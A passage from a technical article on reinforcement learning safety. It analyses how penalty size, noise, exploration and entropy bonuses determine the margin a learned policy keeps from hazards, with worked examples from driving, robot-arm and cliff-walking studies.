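With a ramp penalty, the designer needs to know the gain rate $k$ but not the noise. For a crossing probability of $p$, the reward must fall beyond the edge at a rate of $c = k(1-p)/p$. For one crossing in a thousand, this is 999 times the gain rate.

### Penalties that rule out failure

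Several papers go beyond a low crossing rate and derive a penalty large enough that the best policy never fails. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, do this for an agent whose actions have exactly predictable results. They call a state irrecoverable if no violation has happened yet but the agent can no longer avoid one, as when a car is moving too fast and is too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. They assume that a violation follows within $H$ steps of entering such a state. After the violation, the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever.

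An action that leads to failure can earn at most the highest step reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H$ steps before the penalties begin. A safe action leads to a future that earns at least the lowest step reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step. The safe action is always better if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If failure follows within 10 steps, $C$ must exceed 0.106 per step, which adds up to 10.6 points over the discounted future. If failure can take 100 steps, the total is 173, and for 500 steps it is about 15,000. The penalty has to grow because the agent discounts a distant failure but collects the rewards on the way to it almost at once.

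Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result and make the dependence on time explicit. If $T$ is the longest time between the moment when failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself, a sufficient penalty is

$$L^{*} = \left(R\tau - V_{\min}\right)e^{T/\tau} - R\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's time horizon (a reward delayed by $\tau$ counts 37 per cent as much as an immediate one), $R$ is the highest rate of reward available on the way to failure, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still avoid failing. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, gains one point per unit of time while falling off the ledge, and breaks when it hits the floor. With a horizon of 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, the penalty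 for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and 295 if it lasts 5. They therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two linked events, which in this case means putting the penalty at the ledge rather than at the floor.

The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary rewards. In a second example, a simulated satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When only the target orbit earned a reward, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite earned 1 point per step for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect that reward while flying past towards failure. With a reward function that instead discouraged high speeds, the penalty had to be 136.

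Both proofs assume that a surely safe action exists, in which case any penalty above some threshold gives the same behaviour. Very large penalties can still hamper learning. When Thomas and colleagues raised $C$ in their simulations, the agent violated the safety conditions less often but learned its task more slowly. Gaussian noise removes the threshold because the bell curve never reaches zero, so every aim point has some chance of crossing. The best margin grows only with the square root of the penalty's logarithm. With $k = \sigma = 1$, a penalty of one million still leaves about one crossing in five million. A finite penalty can eliminate crossings only if the error has a maximum size, as the uniform error in the canning problem does.

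Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to noisy worlds in an appendix, but no penalty satisfies its conditions. Their bound divides by $q\gamma^{H}-p$, where $p$ is the risk that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and $q$ is the minimum probability that an unacceptable action fails within $H$ steps. They note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which makes the divisor negative. The problem arises because a larger penalty lowers the value of both kinds of action when both can fail. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under disturbances that leave some region where safety is certain. Where no such region remains, they recommend limiting the risk instead, and expect that penalising failure would make the policy worse at its task.

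Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for noise and settle for a weaker guarantee. Their penalty makes the best policy minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, which may still be well above zero. If the highest reward is not negative, its size is

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

The diameter $D$ is the largest average number of steps that any policy takes to reach an ending. The controllability $\kappa$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. Because $\kappa$ is 1 when outcomes are predictable and approaches zero as they become more random, the penalty grows with the noise.

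An agent rarely knows $D$ or $\kappa$, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it learn the penalty. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty for entering an unsafe state. They tested this on a small grid where the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 at every step and must avoid a square of lava. A random move sometimes replaces the agent's own, with a probability called the slip probability. As the slip probability rose from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. It still fell into the lava more often, because it started next to the lava. In a second task, where a simulated robot drove around one large pillar, the slip probability had little effect on the failure rate.

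This rule is unsuitable for a designer who accepts one crossing in a thousand if the action is continuous and has Gaussian noise. As two aim points get closer together, the difference between their crossing rates approaches zero, so the controllability is zero and the formula gives an infinite penalty. This follows from the goal of minimising failures regardless of task reward, because an agent can always reduce its crossing rate by moving further away. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe their trained policies as very risk-averse. Their method also covers only unsafe states that end the run.

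### Penalties too cheap for the gain

The penalties in published reward functions for self-driving cars can be far from what their designers presumably want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for reward functions and found near-universal flaws in the reward functions from earlier driving research. Their analysis includes the collision risk that is implicitly acceptable under a reward function. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that driving researchers still give too little attention to designing the reward.

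The accepted risk is easy to work out for a reward function that pays $S$ for arriving and subtracts $C$ for a collision. A car that stays parked earns nothing. A car that sets out and collides with probability $q$ earns $(1-q)S - qC$ on average, so setting out is the better choice whenever $q$ is below

$$\frac{S}{S+C}$$

The driving agent in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) earns 100 points for arriving and loses 50 for a collision. Based on these two amounts alone, the trip is worth making unless the chance of a collision is above 67 per cent. The agent in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) earns 25 points for arriving, and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The break-even risk is 71 per cent for hitting a vehicle and 63 per cent for hitting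 a pedestrian or cyclist.

Comparing a fast trip with a slow one is more realistic than comparing a trip with staying parked. Under the second reward function, a trip that ends with hitting a pedestrian earns 40 points less than one that ends with arriving. So a manoeuvre that gains one extra point for speed or progress raises the agent's expected reward if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of hitting a pedestrian. To lower that threshold to one in 10,000, the penalty would have to be 9,975 instead of 15.

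In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), many simulated cars learn together. Each earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, and a car that has collided can drive on. Even if reaching the goal makes one collision certain, the car still nets 0.25 points, which is better than never arriving. We can't predict from these figures how often the trained cars collide, because even a small penalty makes the best policy brake where braking loses almost no reward, and training may include other safeguards. The penalty's weakness matters when safety and progress conflict, as when a car must force its way into dense traffic.

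A penalty can also look weaker than it is. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision during a stretch of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds, replaces everything the car earned in that stretch with a loss of 5. If a step can earn at most 1 point, a perfect stretch is worth 27.5 points after discounting. A collision also removes all reward after the stretch. A car that expects to earn 1 point per step indefinitely would therefore lose 105 discounted points, only 5 of them from the written penalty. A car that expects to earn 0.1 per step, perhaps because it is stuck in traffic, would lose only 15. Because the deterrent is weakest when the car expects little reward, a designer who wants a steady crossing rate should make the penalty itself most of the loss.

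At the other extreme, *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives 3,000 points as an example of a typical loss for a crash. The boundary depends on the size of this penalty relative to the reward for driving closer to other cars.

### Clipped penalties and misplaced regions

Training software can weaken a correctly set penalty by clipping rewards. Some programs replace any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it, because extreme values can make learning unstable. If the designer sets $L$ at 297 but the program clips rewards at −10, the agent learns from a penalty of 10. With $k = \sigma = 1$, its best margin shrinks from 3.09 to 1.66, and it crosses the boundary on 4.8 per cent of actions instead of 0.1 per cent.

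Multiplying every reward by the same number does not change the margin, because it scales $k$ and $L$ equally and the margin depends only on their ratio and the noise. The exception is when the training method adds a fixed-size bonus for acting randomly, because scaling the rewards down then shrinks the penalty relative to the bonus. Rescaling the penalty separately from the other rewards does move the boundary, so engineers should check the penalty that reaches the learner after all clipping and scaling, rather than the one in the design document.

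The designer also has to draw the penalty region in the right place. If its edge lies half a unit inside the real hazard, an agent with $\sigma = 1$ keeps its margin of 3.09 from the drawn edge but is 2.59 from the hazard, which it enters on 0.48 per cent of actions, almost five times the intended rate. If the edge is one unit too deep, the rate is 1.8 per cent. If the edge is one unit in front of the hazard, the agent enters the hazard about once in 46,000 actions and gives up one unit of gain every time it acts. The penalty log shows one crossing in a thousand in all these cases, so the designer has to compare the drawn edge with the physical one to find the mistake.

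Designers sometimes deliberately set the failure threshold away from the intended boundary. *Beyond Policy Support* counts leaving the drivable area as a failure only when the car is more than 0.5 m outside it, and applies separate penalties near the boundary. A car could keep a good margin from the failure threshold and still have a wheel over the edge of the road, unless those other penalties are strong enough to prevent this.

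### A buffer on top of a margin

Designers often enlarge the penalty region for safety, but an agent that learns with noise adds its own margin to this buffer. Suppose again that $k = \sigma = 1$ and the designer accepts one crossing in a thousand. The right margin is 3.09, so the designer moves the edge of the penalty region 3.09 units in front of the hazard and sets the penalty at 297. The agent stays 3.09 units from the new edge, and so 6.18 from the hazard. It enters the hazard about once in three billion actions, and each action earns 3.09 points less than it would without the buffer.

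Removing the buffer solves the problem. If the designer wants to keep one, for example because a warning zone helps the agent learn, the penalties have to share the work. With a buffer 2 units wide, a penalty of about 1.5 for entering the buffer and a further 200 for entering the hazard would place the best aim 3.09 units from the hazard. The small penalty alone would not be safe, because an agent could pay it once and then continue to the hazard for the extra reward. In general, the sum

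$$L_1\,\varphi\left(\frac{m-b}{\sigma}\right) + L_2\,\varphi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = k\sigma$$

has to hold at the intended margin $m$, where $b$ is the buffer's width, $L_1$ the penalty for entering it and $L_2$ the further penalty for entering the hazard.

Driving rewards contain many such buffers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a time gap to the car in front and penalties for a short time to collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) surrounds other road users with an elliptical risk zone. The baseline method in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* subtracts nothing when another vehicle is more than 0.5 units away. The penalty jumps to 0.5 points at a distance of 0.5 units, and from 0.8 to 2.4 points at 0.2 units. Each jump is a small step penalty, so a noisy agent has a reason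 to keep an extra margin from it.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a designed buffer on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal behind two upright pillars, each 30 mm in radius. The policy received the arm's position and speed and the goal's location, but not the pillars' positions. It could still learn from the rewards where to steer, because the pillars stood in the same places in every run, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm. The arm could pass through a pillar and still reach the goal, but it lost 0.2 points for each step inside one, in addition to the 0.05 points it lost on every step.

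Hao then added a potential field, a penalty that starts 80 mm from a pillar's surface and increases towards it:

$$1.5\left(\frac{80-d}{80}\right)^{2}$$

for each step at a distance of $d$ millimetres. Policies trained with it kept an average of 47.9 mm from the nearest pillar at the closest point, compared with 9.6 mm for policies trained without it. Hao trained 30 policies of each kind and tested them with thicker pillars, which amounts to moving the real hazard closer than the penalty region had been in training. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the arm reached the goal without a collision.

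| Pillar radius | With potential field | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| 35 mm | 94.3 | 69.3 |
| 40 mm | 94.3 | 32.9 |
| 45 mm | 94.3 | 22.8 |
| 50 mm | 93.5 | 17.2 |
| 55 mm | 89.4 | 9.5 |

The policies passed about 32 mm inside this buffer rather than adding a margin to it. Near the outer edge the penalty is so small (0.24 points per step at 47.9 mm) that a shorter path gains more reward than the penalty removes. The distance a policy keeps therefore differs from the width the designer gives a gradual buffer. When Hao varied the width from 40 to 100 mm, the clearance rose from 25 to 57 mm.

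A larger collision penalty did not replace the field. Hao raised the penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, training ten policies with each value. With a penalty of 5, the average clearance was 9.9 mm, and only one policy avoided collisions often enough to succeed in half of the runs with the thickest pillars. With a penalty of 10, the average clearance was 17.3 mm, and only two policies did so. The arm moved exactly as commanded, and the pillars drifted by no more than 15 mm. With so little uncertainty in the finished task, a fixed loss at the surface gives almost no reason to stay more than 15 mm away, however large the loss is. Hao tested no penalty above 10, so the result does not show that a larger one would fail, but it fits the theory that a penalty adds margin only to the extent that errors could carry the agent across the edge.

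With the buffer, the arm's path was 19 per cent longer, and in 5.7 per cent of runs with the original pillars the arm neither collided nor reached the goal. Doubling the field's strength raised the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten policies never learned to reach the goal. Halving the strength reduced the clearance to 25 mm, and the arm collided in 43 per cent of runs with the thickest pillars. Designers who use such a field should therefore measure the clearance and the success rate at several strengths before choosing one.

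A gradual penalty may also be easier to learn from. Some robots have a safety filter, a program that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Unsafe actions replaced with the same safe action earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate how far each was from being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments, a penalty proportional to the size of the correction often worked better than a constant one.

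### Limiting the crossing rate directly

A designer can also write down the accepted crossing rate and leave it to the training program to find the penalty. The program maximises the reward minus a multiplier, $\lambda$, for each crossing, so $\lambda$ plays the part of $L$. After each batch of experience it compares the measured crossing rate, $\hat p$, with the limit, $p_0$, and adjusts the multiplier:

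$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat p - p_0)\right)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment. Suppose $k = \sigma = 1$, the limit is 0.1 per cent, and $\lambda$ starts at 10. The best policy for that penalty crosses on 4.8 per cent of actions, so the program raises $\lambda$ until it levels off near 297. If the noise were twice as large, $\lambda$ would level off near 594. This method is useful when the noise or the gain rate is hard to estimate, because the designer does not have to know either. The designer must still draw the penalty region correctly, because the program counts crossings of the edge it was given.

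Rare crossings make the multiplier slow or unsteady. At a rate of one in a thousand, a batch of 10,000 actions contains ten crossings on average, but the count often varies between four and sixteen by chance. With a large $\eta$, the multiplier follows this random variation, and with a small one, it takes a long time to reach the right value. If the limit is zero, no policy can meet it under Gaussian noise, so every crossing raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it.

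Experiments have not shown constraints to be more dependable than penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a simulated robot to drive to a goal among hazards, comparing their learned penalty with two established constraint methods whose limit was set to zero. The constraint methods earned more reward but still failed relatively often, while the learned penalty sharply reduced failures. Thomas and colleagues compared their penalty method with several others, including ones with an adaptive multiplier, on four simulated walking and running tasks. Their method performed as well or better with a fraction of the violations, but it also had the advantage of learning a model to predict failures.

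Massiani and colleagues also point out that when an agent has to choose between separate options, there may be no penalty that singles out the mixture of options the designer wanted. In their example, the agent can stay safe for no reward or fail for a reward of 1, and it may fail at most one time in ten. If the penalty is below 10, the best choice is to fail every time, and if it is above 10, the best choice is to stay safe every time. At exactly 10, both options have the same value, so every mixture of them is equally good, including one that always fails.

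The same effect occurs with the narrow corridor and its detour. A pass through the middle of the corridor crosses an edge 4.55 per cent of the time, and the detour loses 10 points, so the two routes tie at a penalty of about 220. With a limit of 1 per cent, the multiplier would swing around 220 while the agent switched between always taking the corridor and always taking the detour. The average crossing rate over training might meet the limit, but the policy saved at the end would either cross an edge more than four times as often as the limit allows or never use the corridor.

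A limit on the average crossing rate also lets the agent concentrate its crossings in some situations. Suppose that half of a robot's actions have a gain rate of 1 and half have a gain rate of 10, with $\sigma = 1$. An average limit of 0.1 per cent then requires a multiplier of about 1,700. The robot crosses on 0.015 per cent of the low-gain actions and 0.18 per cent of the high-gain ones, twelve times as often. If the high-gain actions all happen beside the same person's desk, that person bears nearly all the risk. In an extreme case, a robot that makes 1,000 moves per round could cross at the same corner on every round and still meet the limit. The designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each place or type of situation, each with its own multiplier.

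Hao points out that constraint methods usually limit the expected number of collisions, so they don't account for clearance unless the designer includes it in the limited quantity. A policy can therefore meet the limit with the obstacles it trained on but fail with slightly larger ones. It can also meet the limit while entering the hazard deeply, as long as it does so rarely.

The limit holds only for the noise present while the multiplier was adjusting. With a margin of 3.09, an agent crosses the boundary on 0.1 per cent of actions when $\sigma$ is 1, but on 2.0 per cent if $\sigma$ later rises to 1.5. Exploration noise also adds to the scatter during training, so the multiplier may settle on a penalty that allows for errors the finished policy will not make.

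## How randomness during training sets the learned margin

Exploration noise can give a policy a margin even if every action has its intended result. The standard demonstration is the cliff-walking grid in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step, or 100 if it steps into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. During training, it picks one of the four directions at random on 10 per cent of its steps and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. This is ε-greedy exploration with an exploration rate, ε, of 0.1.

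The shortest route takes 13 steps, going up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. Leaving one empty row between the route and the cliff takes 15 steps, and using the top row takes 17. Since the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, staying farther from the cliff only adds steps for a finished policy that doesn't explore.

### Two learning rules and two routes

Two well-known algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, reach different routes on this grid. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect after taking action $a$ in cell $s$. After every step, the program moves one entry towards a target, which consists of the reward $r$ just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. SARSA's rule is

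$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

and Q-learning's is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\,\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next cell, $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 on this grid. In SARSA's rule, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, whether chosen deliberately or at random. Q-learning instead uses the best available action, even when the agent takes a different one. In the code listings of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the update target is the main difference between the two programs.

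Suppose the agent steps right into a cell beside the cliff, seven steps from the goal. From there, the best action is worth −7. Stepping up or left is worth −9, because it wastes two steps. Stepping down is worth −113, which is the 100-point loss plus 13 steps from the start. Q-learning's target for the move into this cell is always −8. SARSA's target depends on the next action, which is the best one 92.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time, so it averages −10.75. Being next to the cliff therefore lowers SARSA's estimate by 2.75 points, and the same happens in all ten cells beside the cliff. SARSA passes these losses back along the route until the estimated value of the edge route falls below that of the detour.

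Q-learning settles on the edge route, which is the best one for an agent that never acts at random. During training, the agent still explores and has about a 22 per cent chance of falling each time it walks the edge, so it scores less than SARSA, which takes a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Zhong (2024), in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, repeated the experiment and found the same two routes. The rules above give later rewards the same weight in both algorithms and differ only in whether they account for future random actions, which contradicts Zhong's explanation that Q-learning chooses the edge because it focuses on immediate reward.

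### How little exploration it takes

The exploration rate at which the edge stops being worthwhile can be estimated by comparing the falls with the two extra steps. In the $j$-th exposed cell, counted from the start, a random step down loses $101+j$ points compared with moving on. The agent loses 100 points instead of 1, and then has 13 steps ahead of it instead of $11-j$. It makes this mistake with probability $\varepsilon/4$, so the expected loss over the ten cells is

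$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(101+j)=\frac{1065}{4}\,\varepsilon\approx 266\,\varepsilon$$

Setting this equal to 2 gives an exploration rate of 0.75 per cent. The estimate leaves out repeated falls, random steps in harmless directions and accidents on the higher route, but including them raises the threshold only to 0.76 per cent. The usual exploration rate of 10 per cent is 13 times as high, so the detour is clearly the better route for SARSA at that rate.

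At 10 per cent, by the same kind of calculation, the best route leaves one empty row beside the cliff, and a route along the top row scores about one point less per trip. A small error in the learned values could therefore add a second row to the margin. A longer cliff lowers the threshold, because each additional cell along the edge adds another chance to fall, while the detour still takes two extra steps. With 100 exposed cells instead of ten, the threshold would drop below 0.08 per cent.

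The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives the values for another small world, where going up at the start is the best opening move but leads to a cell where random actions are dangerous. Q-learning values going up at 23.28 and going right at 19.48, whatever the exploration rate. With 10 per cent exploration, SARSA's values are 13.95 for up and 13.04 for right. With 20 per cent, they are 7.90 and 9.27, so the agent should go right. If the values change linearly between these two rates, the best opening move changes at about 14 per cent. Near such a threshold, a small change in the exploration rate can make the learned policy take a different route.

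SARSA keeps its detour only as long as exploration continues. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its values converge to those of the ε-greedy policy if the exploration rate stays fixed. If the rate falls to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action, they converge to the values of the optimal policy, as Q-learning's do. SARSA's route on the cliff would then return to the edge.

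### Exploration as a property of the world

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, give the general theory behind the detour. They consider an agent that follows its learned policy with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a fixed policy $\pi_0$ the rest of the time. In the cliff example, $\pi_0$ moves the agent in a random direction. The agent must find the policy that earns the most given that it will sometimes follow $\pi_0$ instead.

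Shani and colleagues prove that this is the same as an ordinary learning problem in a substitute world, where the interruptions are part of the rewards and of the transition probabilities:

$$r_\varepsilon(s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,r(s,a)+\varepsilon\,r^{\pi_0}(s)$$

$$P_\varepsilon(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,P^{\pi_0}(s'\mid s)$$

The terms marked $\pi_0$ are averages over the actions $\pi_0$ might take. In the substitute version of the cliff grid, an agent that chooses to go right moves right 92.5 per cent of the time and in each other direction 2.5 per cent of the time. Any policy gets the same reward there without exploration as it gets in the original grid with exploration. So for a learner that takes its own exploration into account, exploration noise has the same effect on the margin as execution noise of the same size and shape.

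The same holds for Gaussian exploration, where the substitute reward is the blurred reward described at the start and the transition probabilities are blurred in the same way. The earlier formulas therefore give the reward-optimal margin for a straight edge, provided $\sigma$ includes the exploration noise.

A learner can solve the substitute problem either by averaging over the possible random actions when it calculates its target or by recording the action it chose instead of the one it executed. With the second method, if the learner chooses to go right but a random action takes it off the cliff, it records the fall as the result of choosing to go right.

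With execution noise, the learned margin also depends on which action the program records. Suppose a robot arm is told to move 10 cm and moves 11 cm. If the program stores 10 cm as the action, Q-learning's value estimates reflect the fact that such commands sometimes overshoot, and the policy learns a margin. If the program stores the measured 11 cm, the error disappears from the data, because each movement matches its recorded action. The learned policy will then aim too close to the edge, even though the noise was present throughout training.

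Shani and colleagues tested both methods on five Atari games in which, as at the cliff, one wrong action can suddenly end a run. They compared the methods with a standard deep Q-learning program, which does not account for its own exploration. At an exploration rate of only 1 per cent, recording the chosen action raised the average training score from 8,602 to 11,476 in *Riverraid* and from 1,191 to 1,908 in *Frostbite*, but made little difference in *Breakout*. Averaging over the random actions worked less well, and in *Frostbite* it lowered the score to 794. These results are scores rather than distances, so they support the theory only indirectly.

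### What the bias costs

A policy that allows for random actions is biased, since it is not the best policy for an agent without them. In return, it depends less on the accuracy of the learned values, because $\pi_0$ makes some of the decisions regardless. Shani and colleagues bound the resulting loss, compared with the best possible policy, by

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

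The first term is the bias, where $\Delta$ is the most the agent could lose in any state by letting $\pi_0$ choose a single action and acting optimally afterwards. The second term is the sensitivity to error, where $\delta$ is the largest error in the learned values. More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second, and the sum falls only if $2\gamma\delta$ is greater than $\Delta$.

On the cliff grid, a single random action in the last exposed cell loses 28.75 points on average, so extra exploration there improves the bound only if the learned values are wrong by more than about 14 points. In the open part of the grid, a random action loses about one point, so an error of more than half a point is enough. The bound is a worst case, and Shani and colleagues did not prove that the substitute problem is easier to learn than the original.

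The exploration rate may also vary from place to place, and the bias then depends on the largest product of the local rate and the local loss. Designers can vary the rate to avoid an excessive margin. Shani and colleagues built a maze in which a barrier leaves only a narrow passage between the start and the goal. The agent earns 1 point at the goal, loses 1 in the cliff and can collect a very small reward near the start. With an exploration rate of 30 per cent, the best policy is to stay on the near side of the barrier and never try for the goal. Lowering the rate to 10 per cent in the passage and the two cells around it improved the learned policy. The same change did not help ordinary Q-learning, whose target does not contain the exploration rate.

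### Turning the randomness down

For exploration that mixes in a fixed policy $\pi_0$, Shani and colleagues prove that a policy optimal at one exploration rate earns at least as much on average at any lower rate. Switching the randomness off after training therefore doesn't reduce the expected return. This holds because, wherever $\pi_0$ would have made the decision, the learned policy's own choice is at least as good on average.

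Lowering the exploration rate after training may still improve the score much less than it could. One example in the paper amounts to a choice between a safe option worth 0.8 and a risky one worth 1, which is lost if $\pi_0$ acts at the wrong moment. When $\pi_0$ acts a quarter of the time, the risky option is worth only 0.75, so the learned policy picks the safe one. Ignoring discounting, this policy earns 0.7875 at the exploration rate it was trained for, 0.81 when the rate falls to 10 per cent and 0.80 when it falls to zero. The score drops at zero because the risky option is now better, but only $\pi_0$ ever picks it. The learned policy keeps its margin after the noise is gone, and so earns 0.2 less than the 1 that a policy trained without exploration would earn.

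Gaussian noise doesn't come with the same guarantee. Shani and colleagues show this with a single decision whose reward has two peaks, one on each side of zero:

$$r(u)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\left(e^{-(u-1)^2}+e^{-(u+1)^2}\right)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 merges the two reward peaks into one, so the agent does best by aiming at zero, where it earns 0.233 on average. If the engineer switches the noise off without retraining, the agent lands in the dip between the peaks every time and its reward falls by 11 per cent, to 0.208. It could earn 0.288 by aiming at either peak instead.

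The two results differ in what the learned action means. In a fixed mixture, $\pi_0$ acts independently of the policy, and the policy's action is good in its own right. Gaussian noise moves with the aim point, so the learner picks the aim point with the best average reward around it, and the reward at the exact centre has little effect on the choice.

The loss from turning off the noise can be far greater when there is a penalty in the dip. Suppose a path is 4 units wide, with a post 0.1 units wide in the middle. Landing on the path earns 100 points, and hitting the post takes those 100 away. With $\sigma=1$, the best aim is straight at the post, because aiming at the centre gives the best chance of landing on the path. The agent hits the post on 4 per cent of attempts and averages 91.5 points. Without noise, it hits the post every time and earns nothing. This happens only when the penalty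 region is narrow compared with the noise, and in Shani and colleagues' robot simulations the policies scored higher with the noise off.

They also derive a bias bound for Gaussian exploration, but it requires rewards and transition probabilities that change gradually with the action. A ramp penalty meets the condition on rewards, but a step penalty doesn't because the reward jumps at the edge. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for step penalties, where the exact position of the aim point matters most.

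### A margin from keeping options open

Many current training methods encourage exploration with a bonus instead of imposing a fixed amount of noise. The bonus rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\ln n$ if it chooses equally among $n$ actions. With this bonus, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

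where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy $\pi$ in the current state and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets how many points a unit of entropy is worth. Researchers usually value the bonus for what it does during learning. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, examine how it changes the finished policy, and find that it creates a margin.

Their argument starts from the number of safe actions. If a state offers $n$ of them, a policy that never takes an unsafe action can have an entropy of at most $\ln n$ there. States next to a hazard offer fewer safe actions and therefore a smaller bonus. The learning target shows the effect directly, because the maximum in Q-learning's rule becomes a smoothed version of itself:

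$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\alpha\ln\sum_{b}e^{Q(s',b)/\alpha}$$

If $n$ actions in the next state are equally good, with value $v$, and the rest have values too low to matter, the expression after $\gamma$ equals $v+\alpha\ln n$. A state with four good actions is worth $0.29\,\alpha$ more than an otherwise equal state with three. States two steps from the hazard also lose some of their bonus, because one of their actions leads to a state with fewer good actions. This loss shrinks with distance from the hazard.

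Massiani and colleagues isolated this effect on a small cliff grid with a fence. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the target in the right-hand column, and it cannot enter the cliff because the actions leading there are unavailable. Its movements have no noise and there is no cliff penalty, so keeping a margin would not reduce its expected losses. Yet as the temperature rose, the most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When the agent maximised entropy alone, its most likely path from the left side led to the top left corner instead of the target.

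The same entropy bonus would give a different margin if the designer defined the actions differently, even with the same hazard and consequences. With four directions, a cell above a long cliff has three safe actions, and its maximum bonus is $0.29\,\alpha$ lower than on open ground. Adding diagonal moves gives eight directions, five of them safe, and the difference grows to $0.47\,\alpha$. A temperature that works well for one robot may therefore give the wrong margin on another with a different set of actions.

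### Temperature against penalty

Outside a fenced grid, the agent can enter the hazard, and a penalty has to keep it out. Under an entropy bonus, the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. Every action therefore has a nonzero probability, so no finite penalty makes the policy perfectly safe, whereas the penalties derived earlier are sufficient for agents without the bonus. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty still brings the policy as close as desired to the one the agent would learn if unsafe actions were unavailable. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action is safe in every state from which the agent can still avoid failure.

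Their proof shows how the penalty has to grow. To keep the probability of each unsafe action below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$L>\frac{u_1-v_1+\alpha\left(u_2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}{u_3}$$

where $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ and $v_1$ are constants of the task. Making unsafe actions ten times rarer adds a fixed amount, $2.3\,\alpha/u_3$, to this penalty. For an agent with Gaussian execution noise, the same improvement multiplied the penalty by seven to nine. The requirement is milder here because the agent controls its own randomness. It can keep varying its harmless choices and almost stop choosing the dangerous one, whereas a trembling arm errs just as often beside a cliff as anywhere else.

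In the formula, the necessary penalty also rises with the temperature. On the cliff grid without a fence, Massiani and colleagues found that for any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the bonus for varied behaviour outweigh the loss from falling, and the policy becomes less safe. Raising the temperature to widen the margin can therefore shrink it unless the designer also raises the penalty.

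Ending the run at a failure reduces this risk, because the agent then also loses all the entropy bonuses it would have collected later. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, those bonuses are worth up to $28\,\alpha$, so losing them adds a penalty that grows with the temperature. On the unfenced grid, however, the agent stayed in the cliff after a fall and kept collecting them.

### Tests with added noise

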